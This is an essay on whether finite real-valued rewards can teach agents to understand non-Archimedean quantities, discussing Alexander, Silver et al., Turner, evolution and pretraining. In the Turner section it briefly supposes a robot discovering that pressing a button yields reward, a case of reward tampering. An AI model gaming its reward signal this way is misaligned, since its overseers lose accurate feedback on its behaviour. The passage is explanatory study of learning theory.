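The same idea came up in the argument about dopamine and bounded utility, when an opponent of the sceptic pointed out that finite brains understand the Peano axioms. The sceptic asked what that had to do with human utility functions. The opponent replied that this example showed the sceptic's conclusions didn't follow from the brain being finite.

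Under the axioms, 0 is a number, every number has a successor (the next number), different numbers have different successors, and 0 is not the successor of any number. The last axiom, induction, is that a statement is true of every number if it is true of 0 and, whenever it is true of a number, it is also true of the next.

If someone ranks outcomes by lives first and dollars second, we can write one life as (1, 0) and n dollars as (0, n). We can then prove by induction that no sum of money outweighs a life for that person.

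- With no dollars, the outcome is (0, 0), which ranks below (1, 0).
- Suppose that (0, n) ranks below (1, 0). One more dollar makes it (0, n + 1). The first entry is still 0, so this also ranks below (1, 0).
- By induction, (0, n) ranks below (1, 0) for every n.

These three lines settle infinitely many comparisons because the mathematician starts from a rule and deduces what it implies. No record of someone's choices could settle that many.

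An object's size is different from the length of its description. The phrase "the natural numbers" has 19 characters but refers to infinitely many numbers. Most real numbers have no finite description, because there are more real numbers than finite descriptions. Mathematicians still prove theorems about all real numbers by using only properties that every real number has.

A proof by induction shows how people can handle infinity once they have the concept, but not where the concept comes from. In *How do our brains create Infinity?*, Nunez argues that people, whose bodies and everything they encounter are finite, build it from ordinary mechanisms of imagination, such as metaphors and blends, which carry patterns of inference from one domain to another. For example, people know from counting that every step has another after it, and they know from cooking or walking home that a process can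 be finished. Combining the two gives them the idea of a finished count of all the numbers. Nunez leaves open how the brain carries out these mechanisms, and he doesn't discuss whether reward helps to train them.

The sceptic's retort about utility functions is still a good one, because understanding an ordering doesn't mean sharing it, just as calculating a debt doesn't mean owing it. But the retort does little to help Alexander, because he says that an AGI should be able to understand and attempt non-Archimedean tasks, not that it should value anything infinitely. It is therefore already a problem for him if finite brains can understand the infinite.

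### Did reward teach mathematicians mathematics?

The usual reply to the objection is that premise 3 assumes a reward-based account of learning. If mathematicians gained their ability in some other way, their success is no evidence about what rewards can teach.

David Silver and his colleagues defended the reward-based account in "Reward is enough" (2021). They conjectured that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to get more reward, it must eventually acquire every ability that its environment repeatedly requires. They made the case separately for knowledge, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation. If they are right, an agent that kept learning from rewards for good proofs would eventually become a mathematician.

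*Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander's reply to Silver and colleagues, describes their reasoning as an induction, in the philosophical sense, from these abilities to all the others. Alexander compares it to arguing that the universe is literally Newtonian because Newton's physics correctly predicted many experiments. Physicists later thought of experiments where Newton's physics failed.

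Alexander also asks whether people are reinforcement learning agents. They are in what he calls the synthetic sense, because you could put someone in front of a screen that displayed observations and rewards and have them compete in a tournament of such tasks. But this doesn't explain how they acquired their abilities. Premise 3 requires them to be agents in the organic sense, in which a person's whole life is the task and the rewards are physical, such as pleasure and pain. Alexander accepts that if people are agents in this sense, the conjecture of Silver and colleagues seems to be trivially true.

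He has several objections to the organic sense. Silver and colleagues count an agent's body, which includes the brain, as part of its environment, so he thinks the agent would have to be non-physical. It is also unclear when the reward arrives, such as whether the punishment for touching a hot stove comes at the moment of contact or only when the signal reaches your brain.

These objections show that the formal definition doesn't fit people neatly, but premise 3 doesn't need it to. We could treat the brain's decision-making circuits as the agent and everything else, including the circuits that generate reward, as its environment. Both would be physical. People also learn to avoid hot stoves even if the punishment takes a tenth of a second to arrive.

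Some people think the brain learns by reward. In the discussion under *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, one participant describes the brain as a variation on actor-critic reinforcement learning, where one part of the system chooses actions and another predicts the reward. The participant calls this variation "yet-to-be-invented", so nobody can test it. The Transmitter reports that some neuroscientists doubt that dopamine signals errors in predicting reward, even in simple learning. Alexander and Pedersen describe reinforcement learning as a model of conditioned learning, which is very different from learning to prove theorems.

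Rewarded trial and error also seems too slow to be the whole explanation. Suppose a proof is 40 symbols long and each symbol is one of 20. There are about 10^52 such strings, so a student who typed them at random and got a reward only for a correct proof would never finish. If a teacher said "right" or "wrong" after every symbol, the student would need about 420 guesses. But a teacher can write the proof on the board. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay about slow and fast kinds of learning, makes the same point with a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, which is one bit of information to divide among millions or billions of decisions.

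Students can also learn by prediction. A student who guesses the next line of a proof before reading it finds out what was wrong with the guess, not just that it was wrong. Reward presumably still matters, because it can get the student to open the book. So rewards probably helped mathematicians learn, but they are unlikely to explain all of that learning.

This weakens the objection less than it seems to. In Alexander's formal definition, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation as well as a reward at every step. The agent can be any function that takes the history so far and returns an action, so it need not learn from rewards alone. An agent that found textbooks among its observations and learned by predicting the next line would still be a traditional agent, as long as its rewards were real numbers. A mathematician who learned mostly from books is therefore still evidence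 that an agent can have real-valued rewards and understand non-Archimedean quantities.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alexander's argument also assumes that a reward that misrepresents a task will mislead the agent. Turner (2022) gives a reason to doubt this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that an agent trained this way won't in general come to care mainly about reward.

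In his example, you go out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in your brain, and the thoughts that led you there become more likely in similar situations. Most of these are thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby", not thoughts about reward. Similarly, a robot that was rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may later work out that pressing a button would also produce a reward. It has no particular reason to press the button, because its training strengthened computations about rubbish.

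The arithmetic of a simple learning rule shows what he means. Suppose a program uses induction on a problem with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)),

where θ is an adjustable number that starts at 0, so p is 50%. Whenever the program uses induction and gets a reward R, a standard policy-gradient rule called REINFORCE increases θ by R × (1 − p), multiplied by a step size. If R and the step size are both 1, θ rises to 0.5 after one success and about 0.88 after two, so p rises to 62% and then 71%. The reward enters the calculation only as a multiplier. The program doesn't have to represent it, let alone want it.

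The increases get smaller, but their sum has no upper limit. After many successes, θ grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of successes. A reward that never exceeds 1 can therefore train a tendency whose strength has no maximum.

In Alexander's task with theories, an agent that gets more applause for stronger theories might develop a habit of looking for a theory that proves all the others consistent. It would then choose y over every xᵢ, even though the applause never accurately measured the difference. Whether an agent would learn that habit, rather than a cruder one such as typing longer theories, would depend on its training and how it generalises.

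Turner's essay describes a mechanism but reports no experiments. He restricts his account to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without a model of the world. Critics object that the account fits planners badly, since a program like AlphaZero searches ahead for moves that lead to good estimated outcomes. Turner also admits that some people care about reward for its own sake.

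His position doesn't fully support either side of the dispute over mathematicians. He thinks that people learn their values, such as caring about dogs, through something like reinforcement learning, which supports premise 3. But if he is right about what reward does, we can infer little about the structure of a learner's values from the structure of its rewards. An agent could learn to follow a strict priority from real-valued rewards, and might fail to learn it from infinite ones.

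### Evolution's signal is finite too

One can also defend premise 3 by considering how people evolved brains that can learn mathematics. TechTalks calls natural evolution proof that the reward hypothesis is scientifically valid, though it adds that reaching human-level intelligence by reward alone has very heavy requirements.

Alexander disagrees. Harmful mutations tend to disappear and useful ones to spread, but no organism ever receives a reward for its behaviour. He also doubts that anyone could turn evolutionary success into a reward function. Counting children is too crude, because an organism with 20 weak children may not be more successful than one with 3 strong children. A mutation that increases both fertility and sensitivity to heat might spread for many generations, until a heat wave kills every descendant.

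He is right that selection differs from reward. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the difference as one between two levels of learning. The outer level is slow and wasteful, but its feedback is actual death or reproduction. It shapes a faster inner level, such as a brain that can plan and predict. According to the essay, evolution plays no role at "runtime" once the brain exists.

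The objection, though, only requires the outer signal to be finite. However you measure evolutionary success, the number of an organism's living descendants on any given date is a whole number. Evolution had no richer signal than this, yet it produced brains that can understand Cantor's cardinals. The evidence for premise 3 is much better if the premise includes selection as well as reward.

Extinction is a partial exception. A lineage that doubles for 20 generations has over a million members, but if a heat wave kills them all, no amount of earlier growth makes up for it. A biologist who scored lineages by the logarithm of their size would have to give an extinct one minus infinity. That infinity comes from the biologist's scoring method, since the organisms themselves die or reproduce in finite numbers.

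Evolution also supports Turner's claim that a signal can shape a creature without becoming its goal. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it. People use contraception and adopt children, and a few spend their lives on set theory, which has no obvious connection with how many descendants they have.

None of this shows that reinforcement learning would achieve what evolution did. Evolution took place over hundreds of millions of years across an entire planet, and each person still has to learn mathematics from the beginning.

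### The reply cuts both ways

If the reply is right and mathematicians owe their understanding mostly to instruction and prediction, they are not evidence that rewards can teach it. But then what a learner can understand doesn't depend on what its rewards can express, and Alexander's argument requires that it does. A machine could learn about non-Archimedean value from books, as mathematicians do, while getting ordinary rewards for something else.

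The argument from saturating brain signals has the same problem. If people can acquire ideas without reward, a maximum on reward doesn't limit what they can think about. And if they can also come to care about things without reward, for instance when an argument persuades them to care about distant strangers, the maximum doesn't limit what they can value either.

If the reply is wrong and reward did teach mathematicians what they know, then real-valued rewards have already produced an understanding of non-Archimedean quantities, something Alexander says they can't do.

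He could respond in two ways. He could restrict his conclusion to agents that learn everything from their rewards. That would make it easier to defend but much less interesting, because few people would try to build an AGI with no other source of information. Or he could deny that human motives fit on a real-number scale. He comes close to this in his reply to Silver and colleagues, where he asks whether people who design superhuman agents must have motives that reinforcement learning can't express, but he gives no evidence that they do.

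### Learners whose training signal is known

Nobody can directly observe a mathematician's reward signal, but engineers specify the rewards their programs learn from. Alexander imagines an agent that answers questions such as "What is 5 + 2?" and gets +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It types gibberish for millions of turns before getting an answer right by luck. After billions more turns, it has mostly worked out what to do. If it learns a general method for addition, it has learned a function with no largest value from rewards that never exceed 1.

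This is only a thought experiment, but Alexander accepts there is some evidence that reinforcement learning agents can learn to write mathematical proofs. He cites a 2018 paper on theorem proving by Kaliszyk, Urban, Michalewski and Olšák.

He needs agents that can write proofs for a task of his own. People can design reinforcement learning agents, so an AGI should be able to as well, and if reward is enough for general intelligence, it must be enough to teach this skill. Otherwise, once someone shows that an agent can learn chess, a critic can ask for an agent that designs chess learners, then for one that designs designers of chess learners, and so on.

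In Alexander's version of the task, the agent types the code of a "child" agent within a fixed number of keystrokes, and its reward measures how good the child is. (Without the fixed number, an agent might prefer a child worth 1 that takes 10 keystrokes to one worth 2 that takes 100.) The agent must also prove that the child is an agent and never gets stuck in an endless loop. In a run Alexander imagines, the agent finds its first valid answer by luck, a child that always takes action 0. The proof is that constant functions don't get stuck in loops, and the reward is 0.000000000013.

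That one-line proof covers all of the infinitely many histories the child could face. So in Alexander's own example, an agent gets a tiny, finite reward for a correct proof about infinitely many cases. He doesn't claim that real agents would learn to do this well, and he is sceptical that they would produce excellent children. He has also suggested that machine intelligence might be non-Archimedean. If it is, any real-valued measure of the children would be misleading.

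A program that learns to prove theorems can have an even simpler reward, such as 1 if a proof checker accepts its proof and 0 if not. It then gets the same reward for proving that there are infinitely many primes as for proving that 2 + 2 = 4.

### What pretraining hides

Language models are harder to draw conclusions from. Their designers first train them to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it by people, and then train them with rewards. If a model then proves a theorem about infinite sets, it may have got the idea from mathematicians' writing, and the rewards may only have made it more likely to use it. Turner says that starting from a pretrained model changes the computations that reward acts on, in ways he has not tried to analyse.

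| How the program learned | What a proof about infinite sets would show |
|---|---|
| From rewards, starting with only axioms and a proof checker | Rewards can be enough, given the axioms |
| From predicting human text, with no rewards | The ability doesn't require reward |
| From predicting text and then from rewards | The combination can be enough, but not what each part contributed |

If a program learned in both ways, an experimenter could test it before and after the rewards to see what changed. Even the program that starts from axioms had some help, because a person wrote the axiom of induction into the checker. *The Era of Experience*, a preprint quoted in the essay on its alignment problem, predicts that agents with rich connections to the world will find plenty of reward signals without relying on human data. An agent that worked out induction under those conditions would be much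 better evidence.

Pretraining matters a great deal for the claim that reward is enough, but much less for the claim that real numbers are not enough, because a model that learns by prediction also learns from a real number. A common measure of its error is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If p was 1/8, the error is 3, and if p was 1/1,000, it is about 10. Suppose a model learns to reason about surreal numbers by reducing this error and then collecting ordinary rewards. Neither stage used a surreal number as its error or reward, though we may not know how much each stage contributed.

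### Understanding a task and attempting it

Understanding and attempting a task with non-Archimedean rewards, as Alexander asks, is not quite the same as proving theorems about non-Archimedean quantities.

Attempting the task is easy. A traditional agent that gets real-valued applause for its theories will type theories, however misleading the applause is. The argument therefore depends on whether the agent can understand the task. The Hacker News commenter made a similar point about a simpler task, in which an agent picks a pair of whole numbers and earns more for a pair that comes later in lexicographic order. The commenter thought this task was no more of an obstacle to AGI than "find the largest integer", which anybody can understand even though nobody can do it.

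Alexander doesn't define what it means to comprehend an environment. In his reply to Silver and colleagues, he discusses whether an agent can know its own code, and he uses "know" to mean "act as if it knows". If comprehension works the same way, an agent comprehends a task when it acts as if it understood the rules, and an experimenter can check whether it does.

A program trained to prove theorems could write down the theory y, prove in standard set theory that it is consistent, and explain why no xᵢ can do the same. That would be a proper attempt at the version of the task in which every theory needs a consistency proof. But the program might only be repeating something from its training. In his reply, Alexander rejects a similar shortcut, where an agent earns rewards for typing one particular agent's code verbatim, because this takes no ingenuity.

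An experimenter would therefore have to change the task. They could give the program an unfamiliar starting theory, with its own endless sequence of stronger theories, and ask it to find one stronger than all of them. Then they could change the scoring and ask it to choose between 200 copies of x₁ and one copy of y. If no number of weaker theories can make up for a stronger one, it should choose y. If y is worth exactly 100 copies of x₁, it should choose the 200 copies. A program that chose y both times would have learned to prefer y without understanding the rules.

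A program that passed these tests would understand strict priority as a mathematician does, by following a stated rule. It wouldn't need to have such priorities itself. Similarly, a set theorist can prove that one infinite set is larger than another while caring more about everyday things than about either set.
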